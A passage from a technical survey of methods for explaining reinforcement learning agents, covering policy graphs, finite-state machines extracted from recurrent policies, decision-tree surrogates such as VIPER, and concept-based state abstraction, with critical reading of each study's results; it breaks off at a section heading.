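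The first test used 15 items, or 32,768 states, and checked whether the graph correctly classified each feature of a state as important or unimportant. When the algorithm used 10% of the unfinished states, over 93% of the classifications were correct. With 80% of the states, 98.7% were correct. Topin and Veloso attribute the remaining errors to the order of the splits, because the algorithm always splits on the most important feature next and never revises earlier splits. These percentages combine important and unimportant features, so they do not show how many important features the graph missed.

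The second test used the graph to forecast the agent's actions several steps ahead. The forecasts were consistently correct when actions had fixed results. When results were random, accuracy fell gradually as the forecasts reached further ahead. Such a graph is therefore more reliable for predicting the next few actions than those at the end of a long task.

The third test measured graph size in domains ranging from 32 to 1,073,741,824 states. The number of states doubles with each added item, but the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items. Topin and Veloso conclude that the size of a graph depends more on how many actions the task takes than on how many states it has. However, they generated the tasks so that the expected number of actions stayed close to twice the number of items. Even the largest domains therefore had short solutions, and a domain where the agent needs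 thousands of different steps could produce a much larger graph. The algorithm also used a lot of data. It received transitions from half of the unfinished states, which is about 268 million states in the largest domain.

None of these tests involved people. Topin and Veloso had started a user study to compare ways of presenting the graphs, but had not finished it when they published.

### When a group hides a difference

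Two states can have the same value and the same best action but lead to different behaviour. Suppose the delivery robot is carrying a parcel along the corridor, which ends at a junction with office A on the left and office B on the right. The robot goes forward whichever office the parcel is for, and both deliveries take equally long and earn the same reward. The address therefore has an importance of 0, and the algorithm merges the two states. The resulting node leads to "turn left" half the time and "turn right" half the time, even though the address determines which way the robot will turn.

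The importance formula can also miss differences in value that depend on a combination of features, because it considers one feature at a time. This is an exception to Topin and Veloso's argument that at least one feature should have a high importance if a group mixes states that the agent treats differently. Suppose a lift works only if two switches are in the same position, and the robot drives towards it in any case. The robot's state has a value of 10 if the switches match and 0 if they do not. If all four combinations are equally common, the mean value is 5 for either position of either switch, so both switches have an importance of 0 and the algorithm never separates states with a working lift from states with a broken one.

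Rare features are another problem, because the factor √(p₀ × p₁) shrinks as a feature becomes less common. If the floor is wet in one of every 1,000 transitions in a group, the factor is about 0.03. A wet floor could then reduce the robot's expected reward by 30 and have an importance of only 0.95, below the threshold of 1. A safety engineer would want to see such a feature in the graph.

A graph can also mislead a reader who follows its edges for several steps. To predict that far ahead, Topin and Veloso assume that the next group depends only on the current one (the Markov property). The unsplit a4 group in the factory example breaks this assumption. After making item 4, the agent will certainly make item 1 if it made item 3 just before, and item 3 if it started with nothing. The edge probability of 50% is correct for a state picked at random from the group but wrong for every individual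 state in it. Vereecken and colleagues describe the same loss of the Markov property in abstract models used for learning.

A missing edge is also only weak evidence that the agent never makes a transition. *StructRL* (2026), which uses graphs of recorded transitions to help an agent learn, treats a missing edge as a separate kind of failure from a bad grouping, since an unobserved transition may still be possible. If a graph has no edge from "corridor" to "emergency exit", a reader cannot conclude that the robot never goes directly from one to the other.

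### Labels in plain language

Even an accurate graph is little use to someone who can't tell which node the agent is in. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) describes every node in English and lets the user control the number of nodes. It starts with fewer than 500 recorded steps of the agent's behaviour. The clustering algorithm CLTree scatters artificial points evenly among the recorded points and trains a decision tree to tell them apart. The tree's branches end in regions where recorded points are dense, and these regions become the groups. Cutting the tree off higher up gives fewer, broader groups.

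McCalmon and colleagues group states by their features, their value and the action the agent takes in them. Two states that are equally valuable but otherwise very different are therefore less likely to share a group than under Topin and Veloso's method. The edges show the probabilities of actions as well as of moves, so the graph can also represent a policy that chooses actions partly at random.

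If the user does not set the size of the graph, CAPS chooses the tree height that minimises the sum of three terms. The first measures how mixed the actions within each group are, the second adds a penalty for each additional group, and the third compares each group's mean value with the value implied by the groups that follow it. McCalmon and colleagues leave the immediate reward out of this comparison, so in a task where every step has a negative reward, even a perfect graph has some error.

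Users supply short true-or-false statements for the labels, such as "moving right slowly", and sort them into sets whose members cannot be true together. A statement goes into a group's label if it is true in more than a chosen share of the group's states. CAPS joins two statements from the same set with "or". It joins other pairs with "and" if they tend to be true together, and with "or" if not. Hayes and Shah's earlier method kept only statements that were true in every state of a group, and it produced no description for one group in a pole-balancing task. CAPS describes that group as having the pole upright, the cart moving left or right, and the cart on the left or in the middle. This description rules out little. A CAPS label can also be false for some states in its group, because its statements need not be true in all of them.

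The main example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. The car is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to build momentum by rolling back and forth. The CAPS graph shows the agent alternating between its actions at the bottom of the valley, then usually coasting once it is high on the left slope, after which its momentum carries it to the goal.

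McCalmon and colleagues measured fidelity as how often a graph's action agreed with the original agent's over about 2,000 steps of the agent's behaviour. In four of five environments, CAPS matched or beat the graphs of Topin and Veloso and of Zahavy and colleagues. The exception was a simple grid world, where Topin and Veloso's method could practically memorise the policy.

They also tested the graphs on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one frame from Mountain Car and, except in a control group, one type of graph. The workers had to find the node that matched the frame, then choose the agent's next action.

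| Graph shown | Responses | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

The paper's abstract reports 80% for CAPS and 10% for the next best method, but those figures cover only the 20 slowest workers in each condition. Across all responses, the figures are 70% and 16%. Random guessing among the three actions would be right about a third of the time, so the 3% without a graph means that people's intuition misled them about this task.

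The study does not show how much of the improvement came from better groups. Neither of the rival graphs had descriptions in English, which gave CAPS an advantage when workers had to find the right node. But all workers learned the correct node before the second question, and those with Topin and Veloso's graph still chose the right action only 28% of the time, so that graph seems to have been hard to read for other reasons too. A fairer comparison would add the same English labels to all three graphs.

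*A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) extends CAPS to questions about foils. Each node also shows how many steps the agent needs to finish from there and how likely it is to fail. For "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly", the graph shows 47 steps and a failure probability of 0. To answer a "what if" question, the system forces the agent to take a different action in a critical group, lets it continue with its usual policy, and reports how the two numbers change. A group counts as critical if it is among the 10% in which the agent's choice of action is least random. This measures how certain the agent is, so it can also select groups where the choice hardly matters.

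Students at Wake Forest University rated their confidence in understanding the agent before and after using this tool. For Mountain Car, confidence rose for 21 of the 44 participants, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 15. The 21 whose confidence rose are 47.7% of participants, but the figure in the paper's abstract is 68.2%. The study had no comparison group without the tool, and confidence is weaker evidence of understanding than correct predictions.

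*Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) addresses what the agent is trying to achieve, which a plain graph also doesn't show. The user proposes goals, and the method measures how well each accounts for the behaviour in the graph. An adjustable setting trades the reliability of the explanations against how much of the behaviour they cover. The user can then look at the parts of the graph where no proposed goal fits and suggest new goals.

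### Grouping by the features a policy uses

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *ASAP*, object that people have no intuitive sense of what a state's value means, and that writing statements for CAPS becomes laborious in complex environments. They also consider it circular to group states by action and then use the groups to explain the actions. Their method groups states by attention, here a weight between 0 and 1 for each feature that indicates how much the policy's choice depends on that feature.

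The weights are relative to a baseline, usually the state in which the task begins. One small neural network assigns each state to a group, and each group has its own set of weights. The method then moves every feature towards its baseline according to its weight:

masked feature = baseline + weight × (actual feature − baseline).

In Mountain Car, the baseline position is −0.5. If the car is at 0.1 and position has a weight of 0.25, the masked position is −0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = −0.35. Training adjusts the groups and weights so that the original policy's output for the masked state is close to its output for the real one. It also favours low weights and assigning each state clearly to one group.

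A feature with a weight of 0 may still matter for the decision, because a weight of 0 means that the policy acts much as it would if the feature had its starting value. In one Mountain Car group, both position and velocity have a weight of 0 because the policy behaves there as it does at the start.

To test the groups, Bekkemoen and Langseth assigned one action to each and let the groups control the agent. They compared the results with those from groups based on other information, including the value of the states. The table gives the mean total reward over 100 attempts, where higher is better.

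| Task | Original policy | Groups by attention | Groups by value alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114 | −133 | −200 |
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 9 |
| Acrobot | −73 | −96 | −500 |
| Flappy Bird | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 306 | 338 | 14 |

The last column is strong evidence that states of equal value can require different actions. Topin and Veloso reduce this problem by sorting states by action first, but their later splits rely on value and can still merge states that lead to different behavior. The attention groups perform far better. In Swimmer, they earn more reward than the policy they are meant to describe, so they cannot be copying it exactly.

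The attention weights can reveal unexpected habits. In Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. When the agent flaps to reach the gap at the second pipe, it seems to judge its height from the first pipe and gives little weight to its own vertical position. An engineer might want to know whether the agent would fail if the pipes looked different.

Bekkemoen and Langseth chose the number of groups, between 5 and 11 depending on the task, by hand after several runs. They did not test the explanations on people, and they consider the current form unsuitable for non-experts because a reader has to know what each feature means.

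### Training an agent to fit its graph

All these methods describe the agent without changing it. If a policy makes many fine distinctions, a small graph has to omit some of them, however well the algorithm groups states. *ATA* (Abstract-Train-Abstract, 2025) instead changes the agent so that a small graph can describe its policy accurately.

The approach builds on the observation that larger clusters in earlier policy graphs tend to go with higher fidelity. The agent trains on abstracted states, which makes them easier to combine into large clusters. An agent that receives two situations as the same abstract state has no basis for treating them differently, so training removes distinctions that a graph would otherwise have to represent or ignore. The clustering step then ensures that all states in a cluster have the same action, so a reader who identifies the cluster knows what the agent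 will do next.

In experiments, the graphs had up to 26.63% higher fidelity than those from the best existing method, and the agents still earned competitive rewards. In a user study, people's accuracy in predicting the agent's behaviour rose by 35.7% on average. Fidelity here measures how well the graph matches the retrained agent, which may behave differently from one trained in the usual way. An organisation that has already tested and approved an agent would therefore have to train and test a replacement before it could use such a graph.

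## Finite-state machines and decision trees in place of a neural policy

A policy graph describes what an agent does, but the agent's neural network still chooses the actions. Some researchers instead convert the network into a finite-state machine or a decision tree, which can choose actions itself. A person can then trace a decision by hand from input to action.

### Turning a network's memory into a machine

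Some agents need a memory because one observation doesn't give them enough information. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors report where it is but not whether it holds the parcel. In the corridor it must sometimes go forward and sometimes back, but its sensors report the same thing in both cases. A recurrent neural network handles this by carrying a memory from each step to the next, but the memory is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell what they stand for by looking at them.

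A Moore machine replaces the list with a limited set of memory states, each labelled with an action. The current memory state and the new observation determine the next memory state, and the agent takes that state's action. The robot needs four memory states, named here after their actions. It starts in "back", and "hand over" ends the errand. Dashes mark cases that never come up.

| Current memory state | In the mail room | In the corridor | In the office |
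|---|---|---|---|
| Back | pick up | back | back |
| Pick up | forward | – | – |
| Forward | – | forward | hand over |

The corridor column has two different entries, so the memory state does the work of the missing "carrying" feature.

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) extract finite-state machines from trained networks. They first run the network and record its memory and its processed observations. For each of these two records, they train a small network to compress the numbers into codes made up of −1, 0 and 1, and to rebuild the original numbers from the codes. They then insert both small networks into the agent, so everything it remembers or observes passes through a code. If the agent's score drops, they train the agent further to match the original network's action probabilities.

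The next step is to run the modified agent and record which memory code follows each combination of code and observation. A memory code with 64 entries could take about 3 × 10³⁰ values, but one Pong agent produced only 373. Finally, a standard algorithm merges memory states that have the same action and lead to equivalent states under every observation. It also merges observations that always have the same effect. This is much like bisimulation, but it compares states of the controller rather than states of the game.

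Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the smallest correct machine. One task required the agent to ignore its memory, another to ignore its observations, and a third to use both. The method found the smallest machine in 11 of 12 runs. In the other run, it produced a machine with 50 memory states when 10 would have been enough, and that machine chose the right action 98% of the time.

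They then extracted machines from agents for six Atari games. The table gives the highest-scoring machine for each game, or the smallest one if several tied. The arrows show the effect of merging.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 → 24 | 1 → 1 |
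| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 → 6 | 1,921 → 27 |

These early results come from versions of the games with no randomness, but at the time it was a surprise that machines this small could play at all. Merging did not change any of the scores. The losses in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the codes, which reproduced some rare situations badly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first wall of bricks. The machine never did, so the game timed out and the agent missed the rest of its points.

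The small machines also show how the agents used memory. In Pong, each observation symbol leads to the same memory state whatever the previous state was, so the agent does not use its memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway have only one observation symbol, so those agents ignore the screen. The Freeway agent always moves up, which is easy to see by watching it play. The Bowling agent plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop of actions, which is much harder to notice.

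### Small machines that are hard to read

A machine with ten symbols does little to explain why the Pong agent moved right at a particular moment. Its rules have the form "after symbol 7, move right", but the reader still has to find out what symbol 7 stands for. Koul and colleagues acknowledge that they had not worked out what the symbols and states meant in any of the Atari games.

Two of the three researchers later argued that the merging was part of the problem. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) show four Pong frames that all lead to one state in the merged machine, and four Bowling frames that do the same in theirs, although a person would consider them different situations. The algorithm preserves the agent's behaviour but takes no account of what a state means to a reader. It can therefore assign the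 same state to a moment when the agent's next move depends on the screen and to several moments in the middle of a fixed routine.

Danesh and colleagues start from the large machine instead and simplify only how it is drawn. If a run of states always unfolds the same way, they replace it with one arrow labelled with its length. They combine parallel arrows between the same two states, unroll loops that the agent repeats a fixed number of times, and compress the stretches at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect. This leaves the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. In one Bowling machine, only 5 of 630 states are decision points.

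To find out what matters at a decision point, they compare two screens that lead to different branches. Their method assigns each pixel a share of the difference between the two screens' codes, and the shares add up to the whole difference. In Pong, one decision point opens every round, and the agent's choice there depends on the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the network had learned a separate routine for each. A viewer might wrongly conclude that the agent is aiming.

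The researchers then tested whether the agents needed these choices. They removed the branches at each decision point one at a time, starting with the least used, and kept each removal that left the score within a set tolerance. The table shows some of the results.

| Task | States in the large machine | Decision points | Decision points after pruning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 384 | 2 | 0 | 21 → 21 |
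| Ms. Pac-Man | 728 | 43 | 0 | 3,060 → 3,060 |
| Space Invaders | 1,700 | 102 | 0 | 1,820 → 1,820 |
| Cart Pole | 7 | 6 | 2 | 500 → 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | 2 | −77.1 → −80.7 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 204.9 → 197.3 |

In all seven Atari games studied, the agent could score just as well by playing a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen as input. Earlier studies had highlighted the pixels that most affected an agent's choice, which naturally suggested that the agent needed them.

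However, the pruned machine is a poor predictor of what the network will do next. Danesh and colleagues compare such an agent to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is odd or even. A fixed route would serve the driver just as well, but a passenger would still need to know the temperature to predict where the car will turn. The result also depends on the games having no randomness. If the ball's starting position varied, a fixed sequence of moves would soon miss it.

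The method worked best on two small control tasks. In Cart Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, the pruned machine mostly alternates between pushing left and right, and it switches to the right once the pole's velocity passes a threshold. Someone who knows the task can see why that works. The machine for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly, kept 230 decision points, and the researchers found it difficult to describe concisely. On Atari games with added randomness, different rounds produced mostly different states, so there was little shared structure to draw. The approach therefore overcomes the objection to merging where the underlying policy is simple, but it does not make a complicated policy short. The researchers intended it for other researchers and advanced practitioners, and they interpreted the machines themselves.

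### Decision trees and costly mistakes

A decision tree has no memory. It applies a series of tests to the current state, typically checking whether some feature is above or below a cutoff, and each sequence of results leads to a leaf that specifies an action. Each leaf is therefore an abstract state containing all the ground states that produce the same results. For the original delivery robot, which can tell whether it is carrying the parcel, three tests are enough. The first is whether the robot has the parcel. The next is whether it is in the office if it has the parcel, or in the mail room if it does not. The tree's four leaves match the four rules of the robot's best policy. Unlike a Moore machine, the tree does not specify which leaf comes next.

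One way to get a tree from a network is to record the network's choices and fit a tree to them, but the tree's mistakes can take the agent into states that are missing from the data because the network never visited them. An existing technique called DAGGER addresses this by letting the simple model act and recording what the network would have done in the same states. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) adapts DAGGER to decision trees in an algorithm called VIPER.

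1. Run the latest tree in the environment and record the states it reaches. In the first round, run the network instead.
2. Label each state with the action that the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a sample from the data in which costly states appear more often.
4. Fit a new tree to the sample with CART, a standard tree-building algorithm.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

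*MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the algorithm to teams of agents, gives the weight used in step 3 as

weight(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a,

with both values taken from the network's policy. The weight is the reward that the agent would lose by taking the worst possible action in that state and then following the network again. For the loaded robot in the corridor, it is 9 − 7.29 = 1.71. Beside a stairwell where a fall costs 10,000 in repairs, it is about 10,000. Even if the robot were there on only one step in a thousand, that state would make up more than 80% of the sample, so the tree would almost certainly get it right. A tree that simply tried to match as many of the network's choices as possible might save a question by ignoring the stairwell.

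The weight considers only the worst action, which may not be the one the tree is likely to choose by mistake. If a state has two nearly equal good actions and one disastrous one, it gets a high weight even if the tree only confuses the two good ones. Some networks provide action probabilities but no action values. For these, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as the action value, so the weight depends on how much more probability the network gives some actions than others, which may not match how much reward a mistake would lose.

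*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are significantly smaller than DAGGER's, but that other trees offer a better trade-off between size and performance.

### Paying to ask a question

VIPER can only copy an existing policy, and a small tree may not represent that policy well. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) instead has the agent learn the tree directly, by making the choice of the tree's questions part of the agent's task.

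An Iterative Bounding MDP extends a Markov decision process by adding to its state a lower and an upper bound for every feature, which represent what the agent has found out so far. At the start of each decision, the bounds allow every possible value. The agent can then take an ordinary action or ask a question, such as "Is the charge at most 20%?" If the answer is yes, the upper bound on the charge falls to 20%. Each question incurs a small penalty, and an ordinary action resets all the bounds.

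The agent must choose using only bounds on the feature values, not the values themselves, so its behaviour is always equivalent to a decision tree, even if a neural network makes the choices during training. To write the tree down, a program starts with the widest bounds and looks up what the agent does. If the agent asks a question, the program follows both possible answers in the same way. If the agent takes an ordinary action, that branch ends in a leaf. The tree is an exact copy of the learned policy, so the network is no longer needed.

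Learning from the bounds alone is slow because a reward must be passed back through every question that led to it. Topin and colleagues therefore use a second value estimate during training, which can use the full state. The agent uses this estimate to evaluate its choices but not to make them, so the final policy is still a tree.

The penalty keeps the tree small. If two trees earn the same reward in the original task, the agent does better with the one that uses fewer questions on average. A larger penalty would also remove questions that improve the reward only slightly.

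Topin and colleagues compared the two approaches on several small tasks. One was PrereqWorld, the factory task from Topin and Veloso's work on policy graphs, here with seven items. Another was PotholeWorld, where a car chooses among three lanes. The first lane is safe but gives less reward per unit of distance, and the other two have potholes. The table gives averages over 50 trials. Depth is the largest number of questions needed to reach one decision.

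| Method | PrereqWorld reward | Depth | PotholeWorld reward | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, from a deep Q-network | −4.00 | 5.7 | 46.3 | 6.0 |
| VIPER, from backward induction | −4.00 | 6.0 | 46.3 | 9.2 |
| Direct, with a deep Q-network | −4.08 | 4.3 | 46.9 | 5.4 |
| Direct, with PPO | −4.04 | 4.2 | 45.4 | 1.0 |
| Direct, with nearest neighbours | −4.00 | 3.9 | 49.2 | 9.7 |
| Best possible | −4 | | 50 | |

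Backward induction computes a policy by working back from the end of the task, and PPO is a widely used algorithm for training neural networks. In PrereqWorld, direct learning gave about the same reward as VIPER with one or two fewer questions, and the gap in tree size grew as the researchers added items. They explain that VIPER copies the needless complications of an unconstrained policy. In PotholeWorld, the PPO version needed about one question per decision and received only 2% less reward than VIPER's much deeper trees.

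### Why a good teacher can produce a bad tree

An invented road with ten stretches shows how imitation can go wrong. Lane 1 gives a reward of 4 per stretch and has no potholes. Lanes 2 and 3 give 5 per stretch, but each has two potholes, in different places, and hitting one subtracts 20. A network that has learned where the potholes are drives in lane 2, moves to lane 3 to avoid each pothole, and gets a total reward of 50.

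Suppose the tree contains no questions, so it has to choose one lane for the whole road. Lane 1 would earn 40, while lane 2 would earn 50 − 40 = 10. Imitation cannot lead the tree to choose lane 1, because the network never drives there and so no example in the data has that label. VIPER's weights do not help, since they change how often a state appears but not the action it is labelled with. The tree ends up in lane 2 or lane 3 and earns 10. In lane 2, it agrees with the network on 80% of the road but earns a quarter of what it would in lane 1, where it would never agree with the network.

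Topin and colleagues found the same pattern in PotholeWorld when they limited the depth of the trees. When a tree was too shallow to represent the positions of the potholes, direct learning produced a policy that kept to the safe lane, while VIPER still fitted its tree to the expert's actions and earned less reward. They had designed the road so that pruning the best large tree would not give the best small one, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common. In Cart Pole, with both methods limited to a depth of two, VIPER reached the maximum reward of 200 and direct learning averaged between 198.7 and 200.

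Learning the tree directly is therefore a good choice when the tree will control the agent, but someone who has to understand a network already running still needs a surrogate.

### Can people follow the tree?

The tasks so far had only a few inputs, but an Atari screen has thousands of pixels. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) uses a neural network to reduce each screen to 16 numbers, then builds trees from those numbers for two Atari games. It extends SILVER, a method that Li, Siddique and Cao published in 2025 for tasks with two actions.

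SILVER is based on Shapley values, which divide a result among the features that contributed to it. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the policy's output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. Suppose a robot goes to its charger in 50% of all states, 70% of states with its present charge, 60% of states at its present location, and 90% of states with both. Learning the charge raises the figure by 20 points if it comes first and by 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 25 points. The location gets the remaining 15 of the 40-point total increase.

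Qian and Zhao compute these values for states from 1,000 games and sort the states into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, they look for a state about equally far from both centres. They label it with the action the original network would take there (the "RL-guided labelling" of the title) and fit a tree to the labelled states. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which gives 36 pairs of clusters, so the whole tree is fitted to 36 examples. These are meant to be states near the policy's boundary between actions, whereas VIPER concentrates on states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward. The clusters need not correspond to actions. In the ten examples that Qian and Zhao print for one Ms. Pac-Man agent, the network chose action 6 in seven and action 7 in three.

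Action agreement, the share of states in which two policies choose the same action, did not predict how well these surrogates played. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression (a formula that turns weighted features into action probabilities) chose the same action as a PPO agent in 82.9% of states but scored poorly. In Road Runner, a tree chose the same action as a deep Q-network in only 54.7% of states but scored higher than the network.

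To test the trees on people, Qian and Zhao recruited 30 participants with training in reinforcement learning. They gave each participant a tree for Ms. Pac-Man and a set of game states, and asked which action the tree would choose. They recorded the answers and response times over four trials, then asked the participants to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

- Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? It is 8,493.874, so go left.
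- Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? It is 530.9578, so go left.
- Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? It is 5,753.206, so take action 7.

A correct answer shows that the participant can compare numbers and follow branches. This is somewhat useful, because a person could check any single decision of an agent that the tree controlled. But someone could get every answer right without knowing what feature 12 measures, or whether action 7 moves Ms. Pac-Man towards a ghost or away from it. Every participant used the same kind of model, so the study cannot show whether a tree is easier to follow than another description.

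The test also reveals little about whether people understood the original network, because the researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree. Someone who traced the Road Runner tree perfectly would still be wrong about the network's action in 45.3% of states. To measure understanding of the network, the researchers needed to ask about the network's own actions and include a comparison group that had only watched it play. Qian and Zhao conclude that their method substantially improves human understanding of the agent's behaviour, but people's ability to trace a tree doesn't support that conclusion.

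A follow-up, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), has the same problem. It drops the boundary examples and fits the tree to every state the network visits in 1,000 games. The resulting trees earn almost exactly as much reward as the original PPO agent and deep Q-network in Ms. Pac-Man, and between 98.9% and 102.7% as much in Road Runner. However, the paper cuts its printed trees off at a depth of three for readability, while the scores come from the full trees. Each printed leaf shows the percentage of its states in which the network took the leaf's action, so a reader can judge how well the short tree matches the network, but not how much reward it would earn.

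The new paper also describes a study with 50 participants, but the study's questions do not fit the Ms. Pac-Man tree printed in the paper. The questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, while the printed tree first tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. The questions do match the tree from the earlier paper, so the participants' answers are probably about that earlier tree.

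In Lunar Lander, Qian and colleagues again found that higher agreement with the original policy could come with lower reward. A decision tree matched a deep Q-network in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its reward, while a logistic regression matched it in 73% and earned 198.4%. The regression performed better at the task, but an engineer using it to predict the network's actions would be wrong slightly more often than with the tree.

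The Lunar Lander trees are much easier to understand than the Atari ones because their inputs are physical quantities. For example, one path fires the main engine if the craft is descending faster than a certain speed and is not rotating anticlockwise too quickly. The Atari trees are just as easy to trace, but they test 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen. That network is still needed even if the tree makes the decisions, so a person can check only the last part of the decision process. Qian and colleagues hope to find named features by using models that process both images and language.

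## Choosing which human concepts an agent may use

A concept-based policy chooses actions using only facts that a person can name, unlike the Atari trees, which have unnamed inputs. A concept detector takes the state (often a screen image) and outputs answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the ball above the paddle?" The rest of the model chooses an action from those answers alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) established this design for classifying images. If the agent makes a bad choice, a person can look for a wrong answer in the list, correct it and see what the agent then does.

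Designers usually pick some concepts, train an agent, look at its reward and try again. Raman and colleagues automate the choice of concepts by treating it as a state abstraction problem.

### Concepts as an abstraction map

A bank contains K concepts, each of which is 1 (true) or 0 (false) in every state. Keeping k of them defines an abstraction map:

φ(s) = the list of answers that the k kept concepts give in state s.

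States with the same answers merge, because the policy cannot tell them apart. The abstraction error ε is again the largest difference in action values between merged states. For a single pair of states, that difference is called the distance:

D(s, s′) = max over actions a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

For the delivery robot, a bank of concepts might contain "carrying the parcel", "in the office" and "in the mail room". With all three, the robot can distinguish all six ground states, and its mean value over the six starting points is 7.81. The table shows the results when the robot may use only two. It then takes one fixed action in each group of states that the two concepts can't tell apart, and an action that cannot work leaves it where it is.

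| Concepts kept | What the robot confuses | Sum of distances | Largest distance (ε) | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, in the office | mail room and corridor | 2.29 | 1.39 | 5.73 |
| Carrying, in the mail room | corridor and office | 2.56 | 1.90 | 1.67 |
| In the office, in the mail room | loaded and empty-handed | 10.57 | 4.69 | 4.52 |

The first pair is best on every measure, though a robot that starts empty-handed in the corridor or the office still gets stuck. The other two rows show that ε can rank selections wrongly. A robot that confuses the corridor with the office has a much lower ε than one that cannot tell whether it is loaded, but it earns less than half as much. It completes a delivery only if it starts in the office with the parcel, whereas the other robot completes a delivery whenever it starts with the parcel.

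### The selection problem

The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), sets x_j to 1 if it keeps concept j, and Y(s, s′) to 1 if it counts two states as separated. It then minimises the total distance between the pairs that remain merged:

Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′)), summed over all pairs of states.

The solution has to meet four conditions.

1. Σ x_j ≤ k. The algorithm keeps at most k concepts.
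2. Y(s, s′) ≤ Σ x_j × [c_j(s) ≠ c_j(s′)], where the bracket is 1 if concept j has different answers in the two states and 0 otherwise. A pair counts as separated only if at least one kept concept distinguishes it.
3. Y(s, s′) ≤ Y(t, t′) whenever D(s, s′) < D(t, t′). A pair counts as separated only if every pair that is further apart does too.
4. Among the pairs in which the original policy takes different actions, at least a share ρ must count as separated.

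Raman and colleagues set ρ to 0.75. Of the thirteen pairs of robot states that need different actions, even the worst selection in the table separates ten, or 77%.

The third condition makes the algorithm handle the largest distances first. Raman and colleagues prove that with this condition and ρ = 0, DRS finds the lowest ε that any k concepts can achieve, which also minimizes the bound by Abel and colleagues. They dropped the condition in their experiments because it reduced the reward in CartPole, so the guarantee does not apply to the version they tested.

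Without the condition, DRS can leave one dangerous pair of states merged to separate many harmless ones. Suppose one concept separates "beside the stairwell" from "in the open corridor", a pair with a distance of 500, and another separates 1,000 pairs of ordinary states with a distance of 1 each. If there is room for only one concept, DRS chooses the second because its distances add up to 1,000, and the robot cannot tell when it is about to fall.

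Finding the concepts that earn the most reward is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. DRS is manageable because it considers only the combinations of answers that come up when a trained agent runs. In Pong, 200,000 steps produced 1,951 of 2²²⁸ possible combinations. DRS took under ten minutes on every task. DRS also needs action values, which Raman and colleagues estimate with a neural network. They prove that if the estimates are off by at most 0.1, the resulting selection's ε is at most 0.4 above the best possible.

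### When detectors make mistakes

A detector that works from images sometimes gives a wrong answer, so two states that should look different can look the same. Raman and colleagues prove that if an adversary chooses where the errors occur, every selection fails. The adversary picks the two states with the largest distance in the whole task, such as the stairwell and the open corridor. In one of them, it flips the answer for every kept concept that distinguishes the two. The states then have identical answers, so they merge, and ε rises to its maximum.

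In a task with 1,000 states, this takes only one wrong answer per detector, so every detector can still be 99.9% accurate. Adding more concepts does not help, because the adversary can flip those too. A designer who wants to rule out a disaster therefore has to know where a detector fails, not just its average accuracy.

DRS-log, a variant for noisy detectors, assumes that errors are random and independent. If a concept really does differ between two states and its detector has accuracy δ, the detected answers differ with probability p = δ² + (1 − δ)², because the detector must be right both times or wrong both times. The second condition then becomes

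log(1 − Y(s, s′)) ≥ Σ x_j log(1 − p_j), summed over the concepts that differ.

This limits Y to the probability that at least one kept concept still distinguishes the states. The limit is about 0.91 for one detector with 95% accuracy and about 0.94 for two detectors with 85% accuracy. DRS-log can therefore select two concepts with less accurate detectors over one with a more accurate detector, even if both concepts distinguish the same states.

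The formula overrates bad detectors because it counts a pair of states as separated even when both answers are wrong and the agent mistakes each state for the other. A detector that guesses at random has a p of 0.5, and ten of them together have a limit above 0.999 even though they provide no information. This mattered little in the experiments, where the detectors for CartPole's velocity concepts were at least 85% accurate and all others at least 95%.

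### Results in five tasks

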